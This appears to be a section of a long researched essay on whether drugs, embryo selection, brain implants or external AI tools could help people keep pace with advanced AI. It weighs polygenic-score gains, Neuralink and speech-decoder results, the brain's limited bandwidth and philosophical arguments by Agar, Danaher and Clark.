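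Single trials have found similar results. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), healthy men took a placebo and one of three drugs. Methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning and caffeine helped sustain attention, but modafinil had no significant effect on any test. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a double-blind trial of Adderall that found no effect on many measures of memory, executive function and creativity, although the participants believed the drug had helped them. Such false confidence could make taking the drug worse than taking nothing for someone whose job is to check an AI system's work.

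*Pills or Push-Ups?* also concludes that these drugs do no more for healthy people than sleep, exercise or computer-based training.

### How embryo selection works

Selection begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic uses hormones to ripen several eggs at once, then collects and fertilises them. When the embryos have grown for a few days, an embryologist takes a few cells from each, and a laboratory reads their DNA. Software then gives each embryo a polygenic score, which counts the genetic variants that earlier studies linked to higher test results and gives more weight to those with a stronger link. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score to the womb, and tries the next-highest if the pregnancy fails.

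The average benefit, compared with choosing an embryo at random, follows from a short formula:

expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws) × *r* × *s*

The first term is how far the best of *n* embryos is likely to be above the average one, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The second, *r*, is the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings, and would be 1 if the score predicted their differences perfectly. The third, *s*, is the standard deviation of the trait among siblings, which for IQ is about 10.6 points, compared with 15 among unrelated people. With ten embryos and a correlation of 0.3, the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 points.

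| Embryos | Gain if *r* = 0.2 | Gain if *r* = 0.3 | Gain if *r* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 15.5 |

A better score therefore helps much more than having more embryos. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, and a typical IVF cycle yields about five. Some embryos also fail to become babies, which reduces the choice further.

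### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

Estimates of the gain differ mainly because they assume different values of *r*. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) gives the most hopeful estimate, a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they assumed a spread of 7.5 points. Because 1.54 × 7.5 is already 11.5, the estimate leaves no room for prediction error, and in the formula above it would require a correlation of about 0.7. Even so, the paper's abstract predicts that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. The abstract appears in *New Paper* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI and where Shulman had been a research fellow.

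Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used an existing polygenic score rather than an ideal one. It explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men (a correlation of about 0.2). They paired the men's genomes at random, simulated each couple's possible embryos, and found that selecting among ten embryos gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points, and selecting among five gave about 2.5.

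Karavani and colleagues also calculated how uncertain the result would be for one family. In an optimistic example, where the score and the parents' own IQs together captured everything that genes contribute, a child chosen from ten embryos had an expected IQ of 106. But 95% of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would score below the population average. The researchers then looked at 28 real families with almost ten adult children each. They had no IQ data for these families, so they used height, which scores predict much better. In most families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

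Scores have improved since then, but a high correlation among strangers can overstate how useful they are for choosing between embryos. Parents who pass on variants linked to high test results may also provide more books and better schools, and the score partly reflects those advantages. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them. Lin (2026) explains in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* why researchers therefore need to compare siblings. A team at King's College London did so in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* and found that the scores predicted cognitive traits markedly less well than they did among strangers.

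Herasight, an American company that sells embryo screening, found a much smaller drop. It tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and measured an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.36 with a short reasoning test. It then corrected for the unreliability of such short tests, added a sample of American children, and reached about 0.45. The correction is reasonable, since random test errors don't reflect a child's underlying ability. At that correlation, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 7 points. But Herasight keeps secret how it constructs the score, so other researchers cannot rebuild and test it. The score was also only 66% as strong among African Americans and 59% as strong among East Asian Americans, which would cut the gain to less than 5 points for both groups.

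Nucleus Genomics, a competitor of Herasight, advertises a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain from selection would be about half that, because a couple who chose at random would on average get an embryo in the middle. The gain would then be about 7 points, almost the same as Herasight's.

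Other writers have estimated how good a score could become. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit at 9 points for the best of ten embryos, while *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6, even with an optimal predictor of the usual type. A couple with ten embryos might reasonably expect 5 to 7 points, and a couple with five about 4 or 5.

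Screening is expensive for a gain of that size. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), it costs as much as $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF, which is physically gruelling. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence does not support the accuracy or safety of these scores, and that parents who select for one trait might unknowingly select for a disease. The companies reply that they have validated their estimates carefully. They say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, who have had dozens of babies, possibly hundreds.

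### Much stronger genetic change

Selection among ordinary embryos will not produce much larger gains. Gwern expects the gain to stay permanently below one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for stronger methods, calculates that choosing from 200 embryos instead of 100 would add only one point, and compares selection to flipping coins and hoping that most land on heads.

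Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote methods that would leave less to chance, partly because he hopes that much more intelligent people could reduce the danger from AI. He describes one such method, chromosome selection. A parent has two copies of each chromosome and passes on a mixture of them. If a laboratory could instead pick the better copy every time, for both parents, it would in effect choose the best of about 18 trillion combinations. A rough calculation with a correlation of 0.3 gives a gain of about 16 points, three times the gain from choosing among ten embryos.

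In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom thought that each round might take six months or less, so ten generations could pass in five years without anyone being born. *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells as the main technical obstacle. The laboratory would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would be less closely related to the parents who raised it. A third approach is to edit many variants directly in one embryo.

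These methods start out as moderate enhancement. If IQ followed a normal curve all the way up, the highest score among eight billion people would be about 195. A child of average parents could therefore gain 90 points and stay within the human range. Anything far above 195 would be radical enhancement. At 5 points a round, iterated selection would take 19 rounds, or about nine and a half years, to reach 195. If the parents averaged 130, it would take 13 rounds. In practice each round would probably add less than the last as the useful variants ran out, and researchers have tested the genetic scores used for selection only on people of ordinary ability.

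Some proposals go much further. *SRG 4*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes the possibility of a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* estimates that a person with the favourable version of every relevant variant might be 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of more than 1,000, though it says IQ may have no meaning at that level. Its main precedent is farm breeding, which has changed some animals and plants by as much as 30 standard deviations. Broiler chickens, for example, have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. But a broiler only has to survive for a few weeks on a farm, while a child with such a brain would have to live for decades.

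### The children would arrive late

If a couple chose an embryo early in 2027, their child could be born that year and would turn 20 in 2047. Most people need several more years to become useful researchers, so the first benefits to science would come around 2050. Iterated selection would take longer. If, for illustration, it became safe for human use in 2035 and a laboratory then spent five years on ten rounds, the first children would be born around 2041 and turn 20 around 2061.

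Current forecasts for AI are much earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, so his forecast is for human-level AI, not superhuman AI. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

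On Legg's forecast, a child selected in 2027 would probably still be a baby when human-level AI arrived. The child would be about 13 at Erdil's median date for full automation. That makes selection a poor main plan, but Erdil's forecast also leaves a 50% chance that full automation comes later, so children selected in 2027 could still be adults in time if AI progress is slow.

The delay also recurs with each improvement in genetic selection. A better score discovered in 2035 would do nothing for children already born, while a company can give an improved AI model to all its users at once. In his reply to Hawking, Kurzweil listed the ability to share knowledge instantly among the advantages of machines, whereas even a gifted child has to learn mathematics from the beginning.

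### Whether a small gain could still matter

Neither drugs nor genetic selection will keep people ahead of superhuman AI, but small gains in ability might still help people do AI safety research, supervise AI and compete for jobs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI and use the time to make people intelligent enough to overcome its dangers. He has much larger gains than 5 points in mind, but even a 5-point rise in the average would increase the number of people with an IQ of 145 or more from about 1.35 to about 3.8 per 1,000. If parents selected embryos for 10% of American births, which is about the most Gwern expects, roughly 900 more people a year would reach that level, in addition to the almost 5,000 who would do so anyway. Among 500 selected children, probably more than exist today, about one more would reach it.

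For this to work, the halt must last at least 25 years, and enough of the new adults must choose to work on safety. Ordinary researchers would also have those 25 years, so enhancement is worth the wait only if the problem needs more ability and not just more time. Without a halt, greater intelligence might make things worse. MIRI noted in 2013 that iterated selection could speed up AI development more than it sped up work on making AI friendly, because building AI is easier to divide among many people. MIRI could not tell whether the net effect would be good or bad.

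Helping people judge AI's work better is a more modest aim, and drugs could do this immediately. Someone who has to watch an AI system through the night may well notice more after a cup of coffee. But this helps only with errors that a rested person would notice anyway. A permanent gain of a few IQ points would help supervisors catch errors slightly beyond their present ability, but if an AI system worked far above the human level, few of its errors would be within that range. Employers could also find better supervisors more easily through hiring. Two people picked at random differ by about 17 IQ points on average, so an employer could gain more by choosing carefully between two applicants than by waiting 20 years for one who was 5 points more able.

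The economic argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone can be worthwhile even if they are worse at every task. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or carry out 10 inspections in an hour, while a person can write one report or carry out one inspection. Each inspection by the AI means 10 fewer reports, while an inspection by the person means only one fewer. It therefore makes sense for the person to inspect and the AI to write, and an enhanced person who inspected 10% faster would earn about 10% more.

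The person would have a job, but it might not pay enough to live on. If an hour of the AI system costs $5, each of its inspections costs 50 cents, and nobody will pay the person more than that. The enhancement would raise the person's hourly pay from 50 cents to 55. If a shortage of computing power pushed the system's price up to $500 an hour, the person could earn up to $50 an hour without the enhancement and $55 with it. So a small gain in ability is worth having in the job market only while AI is expensive to run.

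## What brain implants can do, and whether they would keep a person in step with AI

A brain implant could avoid the delay of genetic selection, because an adult can receive one in a single operation and engineers can keep improving its software afterwards. Current implants let paralysed people move a cursor and let people who have lost their speech talk again. Keeping a healthy person in step with AI is a different task, and a faster implant might not be enough.

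### How an implant works

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. A device about the size of a coin wirelessly sends the signals to a computer.

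A program called a decoder then interprets the signals. Researchers ask the participant to attempt a known movement or sentence, record the accompanying brain activity, and train the decoder to predict the movement or sentence from that activity. For cursor control, the decoder estimates where the person wants to move the cursor and when they want to click.

Speech is more complicated. Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerves that control the muscles. A team at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that coordinates speech. According to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, software turns the brain activity into phonemes, the separate sounds of English, then into words and sentences, which it reads out in a synthetic version of the voice he had before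 his illness. Yehya, writing for the university, reports that the team needed only another 1.4 hours of training data to reach 90.2% accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Accuracy later rose to 97.5%.

These decoders read attempts to move or speak, not thoughts in general. The person has already decided what to say, and the implant replaces only the damaged route from the brain to the muscles. Decoding silent, imagined speech is harder. In slides for the German Ethics Council, the neuroscientist Frank Willett (2025) reported a test in which 29% of the words were decoded wrongly, even with a vocabulary of only 50 words. His team has also worked on a password to stop a device from decoding what its owner wants to keep private.

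### Results to late 2026

Neuralink had 21 recipients in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration let it begin a pivotal trial, whose results could support an application to sell the implant. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that this permission is not approval of the device itself. The company has grown more slowly than it planned in an old document for investors, which envisaged 117 recipients by the end of 2026, according to ElonX's fan-run page *Neuralink statistics*.

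Cursor control has improved quickly. ElonX lists participants' personal records up to January 2026 as between 4.93 and 10.39 bits a second, and Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 in October. Healthy people using a mouse manage 8 to 10, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink trained its latest decoder on 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. *The cursor has learned to "teleport"* (Jin, 2026) reports that some of them now spend 10 minutes a week recalibrating it instead of 10 minutes a day. In one demonstration, the pointer jumped to its target without crossing the screen.

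At the end of October, Neuralink released the first results from VOICE, its speech study. In the first week of use, one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary and a word error rate of 5.8%. ifeng's *New breakthrough from Musk's brain-computer company Neuralink* (2026) adds that the company plans to recruit about six people and will mainly look for harm from the device or the surgery during the first year. Neuralink has not said what kind of test produced these figures, and reading out a set sentence is easier than talking freely.

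University teams had already reached similar speeds. Jiang Liuchuan (2026), in *Musk, who is helping ALS patients speak, is not in first place yet*, compares the result with two from 2023. A team at Stanford reached 62 words a minute with 23.8% of words wrong, and one at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute. Jiang is more impressed by Harrell, who used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced over 180,000 sentences, or about 48 an hour. In controlled tests more than 99% of the words were correct, and in daily life Harrell rated 92% of the sentences as accurate or mostly correct. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports that he could also correct the text with a cursor.

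Neuralink has also connected an implant to an AI agent. During a three-day engineering sprint in October, its staff built a prototype that starts Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, when the user silently says "Hey Neuralink" and adds a task. Gomenyuk (2026), in *Neuralink's brain interface gets a built-in Grok chatbot*, reports that one patient tested it successfully. This could be very useful for someone who can't speak or type. But Grok still runs outside the brain, and a healthy person can give it the same instruction aloud.

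### What this means for healthy people

Neuralink's trials are for people with paralysis or speech loss, so they don't test enhancement. All seven British participants, for example, had a condition that made it difficult or impossible to control a computer, phone or tablet by hand, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. But Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink would aim to let paralysed patients communicate faster than healthy people do.

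The cursor record comes closest to this, since Neuralink says it is better than most people without a disability can manage. It shows that an implant can outperform an ordinary hand at one task, but not that a healthy person would gain much from one. The participants have practised a great deal, and a healthy person who practised as much with a mouse might do better too.

Some evidence of enhancement comes from devices worn outside the skull. Olson quotes Marcello Ienca, a professor of AI ethics and neuroscience in Munich, as saying that studies have found slight improvements in concentration and memory from a headset with electrodes. This would be moderate enhancement, and it is unrelated to exchanging information faster with a computer.

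### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Musk believes that people will fall behind AI largely because they communicate too slowly. In 2024 he predicted that implants would reach 100 or 1,000 bits a second in the coming years, and perhaps a million within five. A million bits a second would be almost 90,000 times the current record of 11.32.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing correctly among 1,024 equally likely squares on a screen gives 10 bits, because 1,024 is ten 2s multiplied together. The cursor record equals slightly more than one such choice every second.

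The speech result, 75 words a minute, can be converted to bits in the same way. At about six characters a word, including the space, it comes to 7.5 characters a second. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per character, because context makes most letters easy to guess. That gives about 7.5 bits a second, or slightly less after subtracting for errors.

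| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant | 22 | 2.2 |
| Neuralink's speech implant | 75 | 7.5 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 12 |
| Ordinary conversation | 150 | 15 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 24 |

The last three rows use typical round figures for healthy people. The first row comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, which describes a decoder that works out which key a paralysed person is trying to press. The numbers depend on how predictable the language is. If all 125,000 words in the vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, and the speech implant would reach 21 bits a second. Ordinary conversation would reach 42, so a healthy person would still lose speed by switching to the implant.

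The hardware will probably improve. Paradromics, an American company with a rival implant, reports in *Think Fast* that its device transferred more than 200 bits a second in a benchmark test. The test came before its clinical trials, so the result shows how much information the device can carry, not how much a person can produce. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* reports that surgeons in Michigan have since given the implant, which has 421 electrodes, to a woman with severe motor neuron disease.

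Even a perfect connection would save a healthy person little time in most work with AI. Suppose a lawyer spends 5 minutes telling an AI system what a contract should contain, and 55 minutes reading the draft and deciding whether it is any good. An implant that made the instructions instantaneous would still leave 55 minutes of work. Bandwidth is the bottleneck, however, for someone like Harrell, who knows what he wants to say but can't say it.

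Musk himself gave a reason to doubt that more bandwidth would improve what people say. He said that people have to pick out what matters most because speech is slow, and that they would probably become more verbose with a faster connection. He compared this with modern software, which uses far more memory than it needs because memory is cheap.

### Ten bits a second

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that the limit is in the brain. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A skilled typist reaches that rate at 120 words a minute, counting five characters a word and one bit a character. They find similar rates in very different activities, such as memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 43 billion billion possible arrangements, so memorising which one it is in takes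 65 bits. The best solvers memorise it in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second.

The senses take in far more, perhaps a billion bits a second. In Paradromics' summary, Zheng and Meister explain the difference by distinguishing an "outer brain", which handles sensation and the details of movement, from an "inner brain", which reduces all this to the few bits a person needs to decide what to do. The outer brain works on many things at once, while the inner brain can manage only about one. If so, a faster connection would go mostly unused, because the inner brain would still produce 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk might as well use a telephone, since its capacity already suits human language.

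Paradromics cites a figure of 465 bits a second for coordinating the joints of the body, which is a good reason not to say that the whole brain works at 10 bits a second. The figure also suggests a use for faster implants. A sculptor could shape a digital model through an implant that followed every joint of an imagined hand, and would convey much more that way than by describing the model in words. But most of that detail comes from the outer brain, so the implant would not help the sculptor decide any faster what to make.

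Another objection is that language may be a poor way to get ideas out. Musk says that the brain spends much of its effort compressing concepts into a few syllables, which the listener then has to unpack. Someone who can picture a face clearly might need an hour to describe it, and a decoder that could read the picture directly would save most of that time. Willett hopes that future decoders will read such higher-level representations. Zheng and Meister suspect that people overestimate how much detail their mental pictures contain, and only a working decoder could show whether they are right. Even if Musk is right, a decoder would make an idea easier to express, but the person would still have to come up with it.

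### The problem of contribution

Suppose a chemist with an implant is looking for a new catalyst. If the AI does the search and puts the answer into the chemist's mind, the chemist learns it sooner but has contributed little, and an employer could have got the same answer from the AI alone. If the chemist does the reasoning, the chemist makes a real contribution but works at human speed.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, uses a mathematical model to examine a similar problem, whether people with implants can make decisions that are truly their own. In the model, Φ is the brain's capacity to process information. If the machine handles a decision alone, the decision isn't the person's. If the brain handles it alone, it can process no more than Φ. If they share the work, the brain has to process whatever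 passes between them, so that exchange can't exceed Φ either, no matter how powerful the machine becomes.

The result assumes that whatever makes a decision valid has to happen in the user's own brain, which supporters of merging could deny. It also limits how much information a person can handle, but not how good their decision is. A patient who reads one page of excellent advice may choose much better than one who reads ten pages of bad advice. The model does show why a person's ability to check the machine would fall behind as the machine improved.

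Kitamura also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, so any fixed improvement in people would help them keep up for only a limited time. If AI doubled in ability every year, a person who became ten times more capable would stay ahead for only about 3.3 years longer, because doubling 3.3 times gives a factor of ten. Kitamura proposes adding brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, so that the brain's own capacity could grow too. Kitamura assumes that larger organoids would pose a greater risk to the person's identity, and therefore prefers to combine organoids with machines.

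A person can also contribute by choosing the goal. Someone who tells an AI system to work on a malaria vaccine instead of an advertising campaign has made an important decision in a few words. This is close to Musk's idea that humans might remain useful as a source of will. But it undermines his case for more bandwidth, because people can set goals at 10 bits a second with a keyboard.

### Writing to the brain

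Defenders of merging can reply that these difficulties apply mainly to implants that read from the brain, and that implants that write to it will be different. Neuralink is developing one, Blindsight, which would help blind people see by stimulating neurons in the visual cortex. Musk expects the image to be coarse at first but thinks users could eventually see more sharply than people with healthy eyes, and see infrared, ultraviolet or radar.

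The best version of this reply uses Zheng and Meister's distinction. The outer brain already turns an enormous amount of data into a finished scene without any effort from the person. If AI could feed its results into that process, a radiologist might notice a tumour on a scan as quickly as most people notice a red apple in a bowl of green ones. The contribution problem might then seem less serious, because people don't consciously produce their own best ideas either. A mathematician who sees a solution in the shower gets the credit, even though nobody can say how the brain found it. Perhaps an idea from a well-integrated AI would belong to the person using it in the same way.

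That is a reasonable answer to the question of whose idea it is, but it doesn't show that the person and the AI together would do better than the AI alone, which is what would keep the radiologist in a job. Merging could also make mistakes harder to catch. A radiologist who reads an AI's report can compare it with the scan and disagree, but one whose implant adds a tumour to the scan would see a tumour whether or not it was there. Someone who merged with AI to keep control of it would lose an independent view of what it was doing.

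Writing complex knowledge or skills into the brain is also much harder than producing points of light. Olson reports that Matthew MacDougall, Neuralink's head surgeon, thinks drugs such as LSD and psilocybin are more promising than electrodes for research on plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. He said people were "never going to get that broad targetability with any electrodes" that he could foresee in their lifetimes. Carolina Aguilar, who runs INBRAIN, a Barcelona company that develops brain-stimulating implants for Parkinson's disease, is more hopeful. She thinks such devices could one day raise human intelligence with the help of language models, but for now she wants her company to concentrate on disease.

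Merge Labs, which Altman helped to found, hopes to do without electrodes. In January 2026 it announced plans to connect with neurons through molecules and use ultrasound to send and receive information, without placing implants in brain tissue. This could reach much more of the brain than threads in one patch of cortex, and with less surgery. If it worked, it would overcome MacDougall's objection but not Zheng and Meister's, because a person would still have to make choices with the same inner brain.

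To get past that limit, engineers would have to change the inner brain, perhaps so that a person could follow ten lines of thought at once. Zheng and Meister do not know why the inner brain handles only one line at a time, so it is hard to say whether this is possible. If it is, engineers would be altering the part of the brain that decides what to do, and the doubts about whether the person would survive, or still care about the same things, would fully apply.

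## Using AI as an outside tool compared with changing the brain or genome

Many people want radical enhancement mainly for its results, such as a cure for cancer. If a machine can deliver those results, nobody has to risk altering the part of the brain that decides what to do.

According to Danaher (2014), in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, Agar thinks people can get a cure from machines and still keep the internal goods of an activity, which are found only in doing it. He therefore thinks critics present a false choice when they call it perverse to pass up a cure in order to protect the pleasures of chess.

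### The pyramid builders

Agar imagines a Pharaoh with money to invest in building a pyramid faster. The Pharaoh could pay for drugs that make his workers stronger and robotic limbs that attach to their own, or for machines that cut and haul the stone. The machines are clearly the better investment, and construction machinery has long been far stronger than any human.

Agar attributes this to the integration problem: anything added to the body has to work with the biology already there. A drug that doubled the strength of a worker's muscles would be little use if his tendons tore, but a crane can lift any load its steel will bear. Similarly, the makers of a brain implant have to get electrodes and neurons to work together without damaging the tissue, while an AI system outside the body needs only a screen and a keyboard. Its data centre can be as large and as hot as its owners can afford.

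The example is convincing from the Pharaoh's point of view because he only wants a pyramid. A worker who wants to keep his job might prefer the robotic limbs. Agar's reply therefore works better against people who want cures and discoveries than against those who want to stay employable or be the equals of AI.

### Danaher's decision tree

Danaher sets out Agar's argument as a choice with four possible outcomes:

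- A: People radically enhance themselves, lose their present internal goods and fail to get the external good they wanted.
- B: People radically enhance themselves, lose their present internal goods and get the external good.
- C: People enhance themselves moderately or not at all and keep their internal goods, but other technology fails to deliver the external good.
- D: People enhance themselves moderately or not at all, keep their internal goods and get the external good from other technology.

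D is better than B, and C is better than A, so avoiding radical enhancement looks safer. But B may be better than C, so the choice also depends on how likely each route is to succeed. Suppose that present internal goods are worth 10 and a cure for cancer is worth 30. Then A (neither) is worth 0, B (only the cure) 30, C (only the internal goods) 10 and D (both) 40. The table uses invented figures throughout. It multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results for each route.

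| Case | Chance of success, radical | Chance of success, machines | Value, radical | Value, machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines more likely to succeed | 40% | 60% | 12 | 28 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 50% | 15 | 25 |
| Radical enhancement much more likely to succeed | 90% | 50% | 27 | 25 |
| New internal goods worth 20 | 40% | 60% | 32 | 28 |
| Success means human survival, worth 1,000 | 62% | 60% | 620 | 606 |

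Agar expects something like the first case. When the chances of success are equal, machines score 10 points higher, which is the value of the internal goods. If nothing else changes, radical enhancement scores higher only when its chance of success is more than 33 percentage points above that of machines.

One such change is that radically enhanced people might gain new internal goods. Danaher admits that his tree leaves these out, but replies that nobody knows what they would be and that it may be better to stick with familiar ones. The final case assumes that failure kills everyone, which makes C worthless too. An advantage of two percentage points is then enough, which is consistent with Agar's concession that he would accept posthuman children if nothing else could prevent the apocalypse.

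Danaher also finds it odd that the tree includes futures in which nobody ever finds a cure. He suggests considering goods one at a time. The question is then often how soon each route would deliver a given good. AI has a large advantage here over genetic selection, because the beneficiaries of selection need at least 20 years to grow up.

Another weakness of the tree is that radically enhanced researchers could also use AI. They should then succeed at least as often as ordinary researchers with the same machines, unless enhancing them used up money needed for the machines. The value of enhancement therefore depends on how much they would add. If they raised the chance of a cure from 60% to 65%, radical enhancement would be worth 19.5, while relying on machines would still be worth 28.

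### If a notebook can be part of the mind

Agar's argument assumes a real difference between changing a person and giving the person a tool. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) casts doubt on this with the story of Otto, who has a poor memory and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. In the passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, Otto looks up a museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

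If they are right, an AI system on a phone could be part of its owner's mind, and someone who accepts the phone would seem to have no principled objection to an implant. Neil Levy draws roughly this conclusion. He holds that altering an outside aid to thought is ethically on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal, as Danaher explains in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*. The principle can also make people more cautious about tools. Anyone who would object to surgically deleting a person's memories should perhaps also object to wiping that person's phone.

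Agar allows that the mind may extend into the world and that this idea may be useful in psychology, but he thinks the line between inside and outside still matters for some purposes. Someone studying how cancer cells spread, for example, has to distinguish what happens in the body from what happens around it. In the same way, if changing the brain puts internal goods at risk and using a tool does not, people have a reason to choose the tool, even if either choice would make them cyborgs.

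This seems right, because other things are rarely equal. Danaher points out that someone who loses a notebook can buy another, whereas Henry Molaison, whose epilepsy surgery in the 1950s removed part of his hippocampus, could never again form lasting memories of new facts. Memories in the brain also affect what a person notices, wants and plans, so altering them has wider effects than editing a notebook. Danaher thinks this can also favour internal enhancement, since a deeper change might do more good as well as more harm.

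In *Re-Inventing Ourselves*, Andy Clark (2007) describes when a tool becomes part of its user, drawing on experiments in which macaques learned to reach for food with a rake. Certain neurons had responded to objects near the hand, but after five minutes of raking, some of them responded to objects anywhere along the rake. Clark takes this retuning as the sign that the brain has incorporated a tool and isn't merely using it, though he admits that the equivalent for thinking is harder to identify.

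He also suggests that an interface exists wherever a part can easily be detached and replaced. That gives Agar a principled way to distinguish outside tools from changes to the brain or genome, even if minds do extend into notebooks. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of basic human nature, but people can still prefer hybrids whose parts are easy to detach.

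### Upgrades, privacy and who controls the device

An outside system is easier to upgrade. A company can replace an AI model overnight without operating on its users. An implant's software may be easy to update, but new electrodes require another operation. The brain may also have to adjust to the change. Clark describes a monkey that had learned to move a cursor by brain activity alone. When researchers routed its commands through a robot arm, which added a delay of less than a tenth of a second, the monkey needed two days of practice to become fluent again.

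Tools are also easier to give up. Anyone can stop using an AI system today, whereas removing an implant takes surgery and a person edited as an embryo keeps the changed genes for life. McBain reports Agar's view that a transformative change can also be "rationally irreversible", because the changed person may no longer be able to see that it was a mistake. However, it is harder for an institution to stop depending on tools than for one person. For example, a hospital that replaced its surgeons with robots could not find new surgeons in a week.

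The difference in privacy is smaller. Erler and Müller (2023) note in *AI as IA* that Apple and Amazon have used contractors who listened to people's conversations with digital assistants, and that more than 90% of internet users agreed to terms they had not read, according to surveys reported in 2020. People would give an AI adviser on health or moral problems far more sensitive information. But they could choose what to tell it, while a device that reads the brain might pick up what its owner meant to keep private. If an implant can stimulate the brain, a hacker could also use it to interfere directly with its owner's thinking.

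Manufacturers might use either an outside adviser or an implant for their own benefit. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an adviser to steer people towards its business partners. In Scientific American, Susan Schneider describes the brain and body as "an arena for future profit" for companies that want to connect people to the cloud. Someone who distrusts an outside adviser can ask a rival system or a friend the same question. But a person with an implant would probably depend on one manufacturer for repairs and updates, and could not switch to another without surgery.

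### Loss of skill

One disadvantage of tools is that people may lose the skills they no longer practise. Erler and Müller point out that a calculator gives its user the right answer without making them better at arithmetic.

They don't think every lost skill matters. In their example, Theodore wants a comfortable retirement and has no interest in learning to invest, so he can sensibly leave most investment decisions to an adviser, human or artificial. It would be worse if he left all his serious moral choices to an AI system and could only repeat its reasons. An AI that asked him questions and made him work out the answer would avoid much of this problem, though it would save him less time.

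The evidence of skill loss is limited. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher cites several studies in which assistive software weakened the mental abilities people needed for a task, but these studies concern older software. Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory* lists a more recent survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which knowledge workers reported less cognitive effort when they used generative AI. People may save effort on routine work and spend it on something harder, so reporting less effort doesn't show that they lost a skill. A better test would measure how well people work without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who had never used it.

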